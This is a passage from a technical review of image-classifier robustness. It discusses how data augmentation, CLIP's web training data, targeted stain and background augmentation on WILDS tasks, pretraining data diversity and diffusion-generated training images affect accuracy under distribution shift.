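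### Thirty-nine augmentations tried singly

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, asked which single augmentation helps most. They trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and tested each model on 17 altered image sets. Five of these sets had a changed style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and 12 had digital damage, such as noise and blur.

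Darkening the training images gave the highest average accuracy on these sets. A warp that stretches parts of the picture came second with 43.0 per cent, and shifting the picture sideways came third with 42.8 per cent. Without augmentation, the average was 38.9 per cent. Some augmentations lowered accuracy; elastic transform, a wavy distortion, for example, reduced the average by 3.5 points.

Golpayegani and colleagues infer gaps in ImageNet from the ranking. They argue that darkening helps because most of its photographs have similar lighting, warping because they show objects from few angles, and shifting because the objects are usually in the middle. These gaps may well exist, but the experiment is weak evidence for them. The test sets contain sketches and damaged pictures, not photographs taken in dim rooms or from unusual angles, so a higher score on them does not show that the training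 set lacked such photographs.

The results fit better with the view that augmentation can help even when the augmented images do not resemble the test images. Sideways shifts raised accuracy on the damaged images from 43.0 to 46.8 per cent. Similarly, Geiping and colleagues found that crops and flips helped a network recognise rotated images.

However, the augmented training sets were twice the size of the original and every run lasted 40 epochs, so the augmented networks trained for about twice as many steps as the baseline. Their clean accuracy also rose, from 89.1 to as much as 94.9 per cent, which would normally bring some gain under a shift. The clean scores may come from a single batch of images, since all seven in the paper match whole multiples of 1/256 and the batch size was 256. Their sampling error would then be about two points.

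The paper also tests Geirhos's idea that relying on shape makes a network robust, and the idea seems to hold for only some shifts. Networks that relied more on shape were usually more accurate on the style changes but less accurate on the digital damage.

### Why CLIP is robust

The same question arises about training data with CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. It classifies a photograph by picking the class name whose representation is closest. OpenAI's original version was trained on 400 million captioned images. Its accuracy drops by about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most networks trained on ImageNet. Part of that difference may arise because CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, but it also does unusually well on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet.

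Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions, the wording of the class names at test time, and the loss function.

To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both networks followed roughly the same trend line on the shifted test sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so training with the text had not made the network more robust.

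They then removed most of the text from 15 million captioned Flickr images, a collection that does produce robust networks. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the label. It reached 35.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9 and 19.9 per cent. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet-trained networks. Changes to the loss function or to the wording of class names explained little of the robustness.

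Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their evidence against dataset size as the cause is less direct, because it comes from the earlier experiments with random fractions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which could not show what happens at 400 million images. They also attribute the robustness to a "more diverse" distribution without measuring diversity or checking whether the web images resembled the test images.

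An appendix allows a small comparison of extra photographs with augmentation. These networks trained on the ImageNet photographs with recovered captions, but used only the ordinary labels:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of the photographs | 46.1 | 37.4 | 13.4 | 19.2 |
| All the photographs | 48.7 | 40.0 | 15.8 | 21.6 |
| All, with stronger crops and flips | 54.3 | 45.0 | 18.7 | 20.8 |

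Adding the last fifth of the photographs raised accuracy on all four tests by similar amounts. The stronger crops and flips raised ImageNet accuracy by twice as much. They lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, which tests renditions such as drawings, by 0.8 points, but that difference is too small to show that they did harm. Cropping and mirroring a photograph does not make it look like a drawing, so the lack of a gain on ImageNet-R is what we would expect if gains come from training images that resemble the test.

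### Removing images that match the test

The most direct way to find out whether web images help because they resemble the test images is to remove the similar ones and retrain. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They first removed duplicates, which halved the collection to 200 million images but barely affected accuracy, and then added the ImageNet training set.

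The team measured the similarity of two images by comparing their representations in an existing CLIP network. For every test image, they found the closest photograph in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was even closer. The remaining web images were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs were.

The largest cuts were for ImageNet-R and for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes:

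| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images and ImageNet | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Without 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Removing the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch from LAION, CLIP's training set, lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. An ImageNet-trained network with the same clean accuracy should score only about 14 per cent on the sketches, 36 points below CLIP, so the similar images account for about 5 points of that gap. Exact copies can explain even less, since only 3.1 per cent of the sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION.

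Similarity still matters in these data. CLIP correctly classified 35 per cent of the sketches that had no close counterpart in the web collection, but up to 69 per cent of those with a duplicate. Discarding the half of the collection least similar to a test set also did not reduce accuracy on that test.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned features that generalise because its web data was large and varied. They also noted that their experiment had not removed every sketch from the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and horses. CLIP might have learned from these how sketches differ from photographs, and combined that with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

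### Removing whole artistic styles

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, counting images with simplified or flat textures as renditions. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest and kept only the images sorted with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They found that the reduced dataset from the 2023 study contained at least 11 million renditions.

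The team trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. Its average accuracy on five photographic and seven rendition test sets, after they had removed images of the wrong kind, was as follows:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

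Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell from 39.6 to 17.8 per cent, while accuracy on photographs did not fall. The proportional loss on renditions was similar at every training-set size from 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that CLIP trained on a single style generalises to other styles about as poorly as ImageNet-trained networks do, and that CLIP's success on renditions is therefore largely due to training on them. Their result is evidence against the conclusion of the 2023 paper, which had several of the same authors.

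Both measurements can be right. A network doesn't need a close match for each test sketch if it can learn from millions of other drawings. A small part of the loss may also come from removing ambiguous images, such as collages and tattoos on visible skin. The photograph-only set excludes these as well as drawings, and they make up at least a quarter of the web collection.

Extra photographs helped a little with renditions. Networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

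This suggests an unexpected advantage for augmentation. DeepAugment and AugMix gave a ResNet-50 about ten points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, although renditions are rare in ImageNet's training set, while tens of millions of extra photographs seem to add little beyond their effect on general accuracy. The removal experiment also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' suspicion that drawings explain the success of Instagram pretraining on ImageNet-R, though it used a different image collection. A fair test of augmentation would train two networks on the 57 million photographs, one with DeepAugment and one without.

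On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which test robustness to changes within photographs, CLIP trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the mixed collection. The 2023 team also removed the training images that most closely matched each of these test sets, which changed accuracy on that set by less than half a point. But each of those cuts removed fewer than 300,000 images, so photographs with unusual angles or backgrounds probably remained. Nobody has removed all photographs of, for example, chairs on their sides and retrained, partly because it is hard to say exactly which images such a category should include.

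### LAION-C

Web collections also contain many of the defects that ImageNet-C simulates. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in LAION. A web-trained network may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it is robust to unfamiliar damage, or because it was trained on images with the same kinds of damage.

To separate the two, they designed six distortions that should be rare on the web:

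- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small, unrelated pictures of similar colours.
- Glitch shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

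The team applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, producing over 130,000 test images. The photographs fall into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". The team tested 58 image networks on the full set and tested two general-purpose systems from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample.

Li and colleagues tested how novel the distortions were using a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed from a CLIP network's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on LAION-C were lower and varied far more. Among nine networks pretrained on LAION's larger successor, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common shifted test sets.

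The new test's difficulty is weaker evidence of novelty than the distance is, because the team chose the distortions partly for their difficulty. They set the strongest level so that either people or a particular vision transformer would do no better than guessing. A distortion can make a test hard by destroying information, even if similar pictures appear in the training set.

For the comparison with humans, 19 students completed 11,400 trials, with a bonus for high scores. In each trial, a student saw a distorted image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The best networks matched or outperformed the best students, whereas people had usually beaten networks on earlier tests of this kind. The distortions were still difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

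This is the strongest evidence here that large-scale training can make networks robust to unfamiliar distortions. If the distortions really are rare in the training data, familiarity cannot explain why the best networks did so well. But the networks differ in model size, number of training images and augmentation, so the comparison does not show which of these produced the robustness. It also provides little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar styles or places, because the underlying pictures are ordinary ImageNet photographs.

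### Preparing for expected conditions

An engineer may not mind that training images resemble the test. If a camera will be used in fog, it makes sense to train on foggy images, and if users will upload cartoons, it helps to include cartoons in the training set. Mintun and colleagues accept that adding corruptions to the training images easily solves the problem when those corruptions are known in advance. They also found that training with a simple transformation can protect against more complicated corruptions that look similar, so an engineer does not have to reproduce each condition exactly. On this view, a high ImageNet-C score is useful to anyone who expects noise and blur, even if it came from training on similar images.

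That reply is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than many papers make. Overlap between training and test images weakens the claim that a method makes networks robust to changes nobody anticipated. It also weakens any single-benchmark ranking of augmentation against model size or training data, as the reversal between the ResNet-50 and the ResNeSt-50 shows. Similarly, CLIP's score on ImageNet-R is good evidence that it can classify drawings, but not that a network can learn to do so from photographs.

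Overlap does not weaken comparisons of clean accuracy, because those test images are supposed to resemble the training images. The findings of Steiner and colleagues about ten times the data therefore still hold, as do the exchange rates on CINIC-10's own test images.

Mintun and colleagues recommend choosing a method using one set of corruptions and running the final test on very different ones. ImageNet-C includes extra corruptions for development, but they are too similar to the main 15 for this. Overlap between training and test images is easier to control for augmentation than for web data, because an engineer can delete a transformation from a list but needs a reliable classifier to find every drawing among 200 million images.

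Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, applied this kind of control to factory inspection, where a program looks for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They tested detectors on images that they had randomly left alone, darkened or zoomed out. Their own training recipe included brightness and zoom-out augmentation, so they trained a second model without either. The score is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random faulty image above a random normal one:

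| Detector | Unaltered images | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Full training recipe | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Without brightness or zoom-out augmentation | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| CSAD, an earlier method | 97.7 | 68.1 |
| SALAD, an earlier method | 96.4 | 62.3 |

The overlapping augmentations raised both scores by about 1.7 points but did not reduce the drop between them, so most of the detector's robustness must come from something else. Efe and Temizel attribute it to training on both normal images and artificial faults, whereas the earlier methods score an image partly by its distance from normal ones. Efe and Temizel made all the changes with software, so they make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

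## Evidence from tasks with their own training sets

Efe and Temizel altered their test images with software. In many real tasks the shift arises without anyone's help, because the training and test images come from different hospitals, cameras or years. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected a set of such tasks. Three of them recur in comparisons of augmentation, pretraining and model size:

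- Camelyon17 is the tumour-detection task from Miller and colleagues' survey. The training patches of stained tissue come from three hospitals and the test patches from another.
- In iWildCam, a network names the animal species in photographs from fixed, automatic cameras. The test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training images.
- In FMoW, it classifies satellite images. The test images are from later years, and researchers often report accuracy for the region of the world where the network does worst.

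Each task has its own training images, so researchers train or fine-tune a network on them instead of testing a classifier already trained on ImageNet. Below, a "site" is a hospital, camera or region.

### Nineteen methods on six datasets

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 networks to compare 19 methods on Camelyon17, iWildCam and four simpler datasets of toys and coloured shapes. The methods were five architectures, four ready-made augmentation policies, one learned augmentation, ImageNet pretraining, and eight more specialised algorithms, most of which try to make a network ignore the site.

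The team built three kinds of shift into the data. Suppose a network has to recognise shapes and colour is irrelevant. In the first kind of shift, colour and shape are correlated in training (nearly all the hearts are red, say) but not in the test. In the second, the training set contains only a few blue shapes, and in the third it contains none. On Camelyon17, the hospital takes the place of colour. Under the first kind of shift, nearly all the training patches from one hospital show tumours, and almost none from another do.

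On average across the six datasets, ImageNet pretraining and a basic augmentation of random crops and colour changes both helped under all three shifts. RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment were less reliable. The learned augmentation did best when the irrelevant feature was correlated with the label. It uses a generative network to make an image look as if it came from another site, while keeping the label. Unlike the ready-made policies, it requires a record of which site each training image came from.

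However, four of the six datasets are simple, and they dominate the averages. When the test sites were entirely new, pretraining did best on all four simple datasets but on neither of the real ones. On Camelyon17, the best methods were augmentation and DANN, an algorithm that penalises a network if a second network can predict the hospital from its internal signals. On iWildCam, the best methods were two plain architectures, a vision transformer and a small network without convolutions.

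Those two architectures were the largest and the smallest in the study, with 86 million and 3.3 million parameters, so model size can't explain their success. Among the ResNets, the deeper ones did best only some of the time. Wiles and colleagues caution that pretraining all the architectures might have changed their ranking.

Wiles and colleagues also tried the operations in RandAugment one at a time. Colour changes helped on most datasets but hurt performance on Camelyon17. Inverting the colours helped on two of the simple datasets but hurt performance on two others and on iWildCam. They conclude that an augmentation helps if it imitates something that varies in the data, and otherwise may waste part of the network's capacity. This agrees with the ImageNet evidence on noise, blur and artistic styles.

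The ready-made augmentations did poorly when the team shrank the training set. This result is harder to reconcile with the earlier evidence from galaxies and aerial photographs, where augmentation helped most with the fewest images. The way the team shrank the data may explain the difference. In these runs about one training image in a thousand came from the rare group, so a set of 10,000 images would have had only about ten of them, and cropping or recolouring the other 9,990 does not make up for having so few.

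The difficulty of a shift also depends on what the network has to predict. On one of the simple datasets, the methods differed clearly in how well they recognised a shape in an unseen colour, but all of them were almost perfect at recognising the colour of an unseen shape.

### Changing only what should not matter

Some differences between sites help to identify the animal, so the advice to imitate what varies is incomplete. Elephants do not live in Guatemala, for example, so a Guatemalan forest in the background helps to rule them out. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) recommend randomising the features that vary between sites but have no real connection with the label, and preserving those that help to predict it.

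In Camelyon17, the augmentation should randomise the colour of the stain. Laboratories dye tissue with hematoxylin and eosin to make the cells visible, and the shades differ between hospitals. Within the training hospitals, patches with and without tumours happen to differ in average colour, so a network can learn a colour threshold that works there and fails elsewhere. The hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, which affects how the cells look. That information is useful, so the augmentation should not distort the cells.

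The method, which Gao and colleagues took from earlier medical research, first estimates how much of each dye is present at each pixel. Let x be the pixel's brightness in red, green and blue, and let M be a matrix of how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. The amounts of dye are

s = −ln(x) M⁻¹.

The program draws random numbers α, close to 1, and β, close to 0, replaces s with αs + β, and converts the result back into a colour:

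x′ = exp(−(αs + β)M).

With a single dye and M = 1, a pixel that lets through half the light has s = 0.69. If α = 1.1 and β = 0, s rises to 0.76 and the pixel then lets through 47 per cent of the light. The patch looks as if a laboratory had stained it slightly more heavily, and every cell keeps its shape.

This may explain why colour changes worsened results on Camelyon17 in Wiles and colleagues' study but greatly improved them in this one. An ordinary colour change doesn't account for the dyes and can produce shades that no laboratory would. But the two studies used different networks and settings, and neither tested this explanation.

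For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto an empty photograph from a training camera that had also recorded the species. This varies the individual trees and rocks while roughly preserving the habitat. The iWildCam scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 score for zebras, for example, combines the share of "zebra" labels that are correct with the share of zebras that are labeled correctly.

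| Augmentation | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 65.2 | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| CutMix | 84.7 | 60.9 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| Mixup | 86.9 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 28.9 |
| RandAugment | 94.9 | 75.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| Targeted | 96.7 | 90.5 | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Targeted augmentation beat RandAugment, the best of the generic policies, by 15.2 points at the new hospital in Camelyon17 and by 3.2 at the new cameras. Results on Camelyon17 vary widely between runs, so its scores are averages over 20 runs, and the 15.2-point gap is far too large to be chance. But Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, and the gain might be smaller at a hospital whose stains look more like those in the training set.

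CutMix lowered all four scores and mixup lowered three. Gao and colleagues suggest that blending two patches also blends the shapes of their cells.

Preserving the habitat also raised the score at new cameras. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera gave a score of 34.7, compared with 36.5 under the same-species rule. Pasting only within the same country gave 36.7, which suggests that the same-species rule is a good substitute for knowing each camera's location.

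On iWildCam, generic augmentation moved networks along the trend line that Miller and colleagues had fitted, while targeted augmentation moved them above it. Miller and colleagues' simple model of the line would predict this, since only the targeted augmentation is related to the shift.

### Why more images from the same sites may not help

Gao and colleagues also analyse a linear model in which each site has p hidden attributes, a few of which help to predict the label. Let D be the number of training sites. Let C be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores everything that varies between sites. If D is smaller than p, a model trained without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least

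C × (1 − D/p).

With 505 attributes and 50 sites, this comes to 90 per cent of C. The result assumes unlimited images from every site, so new sites can lower the bound, but more images from the same sites or generic augmentation cannot. Targeted augmentation stops the model from relying on the misleading attributes. Once there are enough sites for the few useful attributes, the model's extra error falls roughly as fast as (log D)/D, or faster.

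In simulations with 5,000 training examples, generic augmentation somewhat lowered the error at new sites by discouraging the model from memorising individual examples. With 100,000 examples, it made no difference.

The model is far simpler than a deep network, but it clarifies what "more data" should mean in these tasks. Adding a few thousand patches from a second hospital increases D, but labeling another million from the first hospital does not. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' experiments on random fractions of ImageNet.

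### Targeted augmentation against a much larger model

Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment with CLIP, using a version whose image network is a large vision transformer. The smaller networks in this comparison are a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch for Camelyon17 and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for iWildCam:

| Network and augmentation | Camelyon17, new hospital | iWildCam, new cameras |
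|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, none | 65.2 | 30.2 |
| Smaller network, targeted | 90.5 | 36.5 |
| CLIP, none | 96.0 | 43.5 |
| CLIP, targeted | 97.1 | 45.5 |

CLIP without the targeted augmentation did better than the smaller networks with it. With CLIP, the benefit of the augmentation shrank from 25.3 points to 1.1 on tissue images (Camelyon17) and from 6.3 to 2.0 on wildlife images. Here a large pretrained network replaced most of the augmentation's benefit, but the 1.1 points left on Camelyon17 are still more than a quarter of CLIP's remaining errors there.

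The comparison doesn't show which kind of scale was responsible, because CLIP has more parameters than the smaller networks, far more training images and a different architecture. A cleaner test would fine-tune small and large networks with the same pretraining, each with and without stain changes.

Targeted augmentation also depends on knowledge that an engineer may not have. For tissue slides, the engineer has to know how each dye absorbs light and that differences in stain colour come from the laboratory rather than the tissue. For wildlife photographs, the method needs an outline of every animal and a record of which camera took each photograph. The experiment with arbitrary backgrounds shows that a wrong guess about which features matter can hurt performance.

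Gao and colleagues suggest learning targeted augmentations from data, much as Wiles and colleagues did with their repainting network. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) applies targeted augmentation to an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

### What matters in the pretraining images

Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining puts networks on a higher trend line on iWildCam. To find out why, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining images in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. For each version, they fine-tuned several kinds of network, from AlexNet to ResNeXt, and plotted their scores at new cameras against their scores at the training cameras.

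The number of pretraining images had the largest effect. Using fewer images lowered the line, but with 25,000, about a fifth of the size of iWildCam's own training set, it was still well above the line for networks trained from scratch. The benefit disappeared at 5,000 images.

Label detail mattered less. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered robustness slightly, and reducing them to 37 made little further difference. Robustness dropped clearly again at 17 classes. Even with five classes, the networks were considerably more robust than those without pretraining.

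With the total number of images fixed, taking them from many classes instead of a few had no visible effect. Having a broad class cover twelve narrower ones instead of four also had no visible effect.

Most surprisingly, pretraining on ImageNet's animals gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its inanimate objects, although the task was only to recognise animals. Animals in the pictures of objects are unlikely to explain this, since only about 1 per cent of a sample of ImageNet images had labels of both kinds. Pretraining on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, also did no better than pretraining on an equal number of ImageNet photographs.

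The realism of the images did matter. Computer-drawn fractals helped much less than photographs, even when there were ten times as many of them. Smaller quantities of realistic generated pictures helped almost as much as photographs.

Extra training images do not always have to resemble the test images to help. CLIP needed drawings in its training data to do well on drawings, but on iWildCam, photographs of furniture and tools prepared a network for new cameras just as well as photographs of animals did. Perhaps the networks learned to cope with changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which affect photographs of any subject. Ramanujan and colleagues similarly suggest that a varied set of classes teaches a network useful invariances.

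They name the amount of data as the main influence, but their results suggest that its effect levels off. The CLIP networks they fine-tuned had been pretrained on 15 million to 400 million captioned images, but all fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million. The extra images and larger networks could raise the score, as in Gao and colleagues' table, without adding effective robustness. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds did add effective robustness, but it left ResNet-50 seven points behind plain CLIP at the new cameras. For those cameras, an engineer would choose CLIP and train it with the pasted images too.

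The benefit of pretraining also depends on the shift. Ramanujan and colleagues call it an important open question why pretraining improves accuracy on shifted data, at a given in-distribution accuracy, for iWildCam but not for FMoW. Their findings about the quantity, labels and realism of pretraining data come mainly from iWildCam, a wildlife task, so they may not apply to tissue slides.

### Deeper networks with everything else fixed

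ResNet-152 consistently beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether extra layers also help on tasks with their own training sets. They mainly studied generative classifiers, which learn what the images in each class look like and pick the class that makes a new image most probable. Their model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50, so they had to check whether size explained the model's lead.

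ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 were trained from scratch on Camelyon17, FMoW and Waterbirds, with ordinary flips and crops and 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In Waterbirds, most training photographs show water birds against water and land birds against land. The score is accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, such as water birds on land. Extra layers did not improve the score on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did not improve the score further.

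This test is useful because the team tuned each size separately, but it covers a narrow range, since ResNet-152 has only about 2.4 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Training from scratch may also have held back the deeper networks, as the lack of extra pretraining images held back Steiner and colleagues' largest transformer. The experiment is therefore evidence against enlarging a network without changing anything else, but it does not show whether a larger network helps when combined with pretraining or stronger augmentation.

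Increasing the size of the generative classifiers also had mixed results. A larger one did better on FMoW, but on Camelyon17 a network 5.5 times smaller was significantly more accurate on images from the new hospital, probably because the larger one overfitted.

The training method mattered more than the number of layers. The generative classifier scored 90.8 per cent at the new hospital, compared with 78.3 per cent for the best ordinary ResNet. It matched the 90.5 per cent that Gao and colleagues reached with stain changes, but used no knowledge of stains. It is very slow, though, because classifying one patch takes 200 passes through the network, and Li, Kumar and Pathak describe that much computation as impractical.

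### Which ImageNet findings carry over

In these tasks too, augmentation generally helps most when it imitates the shift. Stain changes and pasted backgrounds imitate the differences between sites and bring large gains, while generic policies bring smaller gains or do harm, much as they did on the French shopfronts. Still, even generic augmentation can help, as when RandAugment added ten points at the new hospital in Camelyon17, far more than most augmentations add on a natural ImageNet shift.

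Larger networks help less reliably on these tasks than on ImageNet. Adding layers alone usually did not improve results, and the ranking of architectures changed from one dataset to the next. One likely reason is that the training data come from few sites. A larger network can fit images from three hospitals more closely without getting better at classifying images from a fourth.

The effect of pretraining varied by dataset. It added little effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a clear amount on iWildCam and none on FMoW. On Camelyon17, Wiles and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining did not always help, yet CLIP scored 96 per cent there. CLIP's training may have been broad enough to cover something that ImageNet lacks, or the model's size or architecture may have made the difference.

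High clean accuracy is also a weaker guarantee of robustness on these tasks than on ImageNet, as the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals in Camelyon17 shows. Wiles and colleagues found no way to tell from a dataset alone which method would work best on it. They also compared two ways of choosing settings, one using images from the training sites and the other using images from a separate, unfamiliar site. Neither was consistently better, and the methods ranked much the same either way.

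## Generated images compared with real ones

The learned augmentation in Wiles and colleagues' study altered existing photographs to look as if they came from another site. A text-to-image model instead makes new pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Most of these models use diffusion. During training, the program adds random noise to a captioned image, and the network learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 to 1,000 steps.

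To build a training set, an engineer puts a class name in the prompt, such as "a photo of a canoe", and labels the resulting image "canoe". No one has to label the image by hand, but the label is wrong if the image shows a kayak. A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Raising it makes the object easier to recognise but makes images of the same class more alike.

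Training on generated images falls between augmentation and data collection. Nobody takes or labels new photographs, but the generator adds information from its own, much larger training set. Stable Diffusion, an open model that most of these studies use, was trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned images from the web, more than a thousand times as many as ImageNet-1k. A generator trained only on the classifier's own training images, the "closed-set" case in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), adds no outside information and is closer to an elaborate augmentation.

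### Adding generated images to ImageNet

In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) used Imagen, a Google model. Its main network has 2 billion parameters and makes pictures 64 pixels wide, which two smaller networks enlarge to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. With plain class names as prompts, Imagen's pictures made a very poor training set. The team therefore fine-tuned the first two networks on the ImageNet training photographs and lowered the guidance. They then generated 1.2 million pictures in the same class proportions as ImageNet and trained classifiers on the real images, the generated ones or both:

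| Classifier | Real only | Generated only | Both | Gain over real only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.2 | 71.3 | 79.7 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6 | 72.4 | 80.2 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-RS-50 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 83.1 | 0.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.9 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 1.1 |

(The ResNet-RS networks come from Bello and colleagues' work on better training recipes.)

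Classifiers did worse when generated images replaced the real ones, but adding generated images to the real ones helped. The addition raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy to that of a ResNet-101 trained on real images alone. The gain was much smaller for the ResNet-RS networks, perhaps because their longer training and better-tuned regularisation already provide some of the same benefit. Part of the gain from adding generated images may also come from longer training. The paper lists one number of epochs for each network, and training on twice as many images for the same number of epochs means twice as many updates.

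The benefit did not grow with more pictures. These are ResNet-50's accuracies as the generated share rose:

| Generated images per real image | 256-pixel pictures | 1,024-pixel pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| 1 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| 2 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| 9 | 75.0 | 73.7 |

Azizi and colleagues write that the accuracy gain remains significant up to four or five times the size of the real set, but in their own results it is gone at four times. They suggest that bias in the generator may be responsible. Bias-variance theory would predict this, because the network increasingly fits the generator's distribution instead of ImageNet's as the share of generated images rises. At 64 pixels, though, accuracy kept rising up to nine generated images per real one, possibly because such small real images hold less information and leave more room for improvement.

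The method requires a lot of computation. Fine-tuning ran on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips for 700,000 steps of 2,048 images, or about 1.4 billion image presentations, compared with about 170 million for training ResNet-50 on the real photographs for 130 epochs. Generating each picture then takes 1,000 passes through the 2-billion-parameter network, or 1.2 billion passes for the whole set, not counting any enlargement of the pictures. The paper gives no total generation time, but training a ResNet-101 instead would almost certainly have taken far less computation. However, the generated pictures can be used to train many classifiers, and the improved ResNet-50 is no slower to use.

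### How accuracy grows with generated images

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, drew learning curves for vision transformers trained only on generated pictures. They used up to 64 million from Stable Diffusion and up to 8 million each from Imagen and Muse, another Google model, without fine-tuning any of the three. They then measured the loss L on real ImageNet validation images and fitted a power law:

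L(D) = L(1.3 million) × (D ÷ 1.3 million)^(−k).

Here D is the number of training images and k is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling D would lower the loss by 19 per cent if k were 0.3 and by 10 per cent if k were 0.15.

The law held from 125,000 to about 4 million generated images. The slope was steeper for real images than for generated ones, even after Fan and colleagues had tuned the prompts and guidance. They plot the slopes without giving their values, but they do report accuracy on ImageNetV2. A network trained on 500,000 real images scored 55.7 per cent. With the best prompts for Stable Diffusion, training on 500,000 generated images gave 36.7 per cent, and training on 64 million gave 55.0 per cent.

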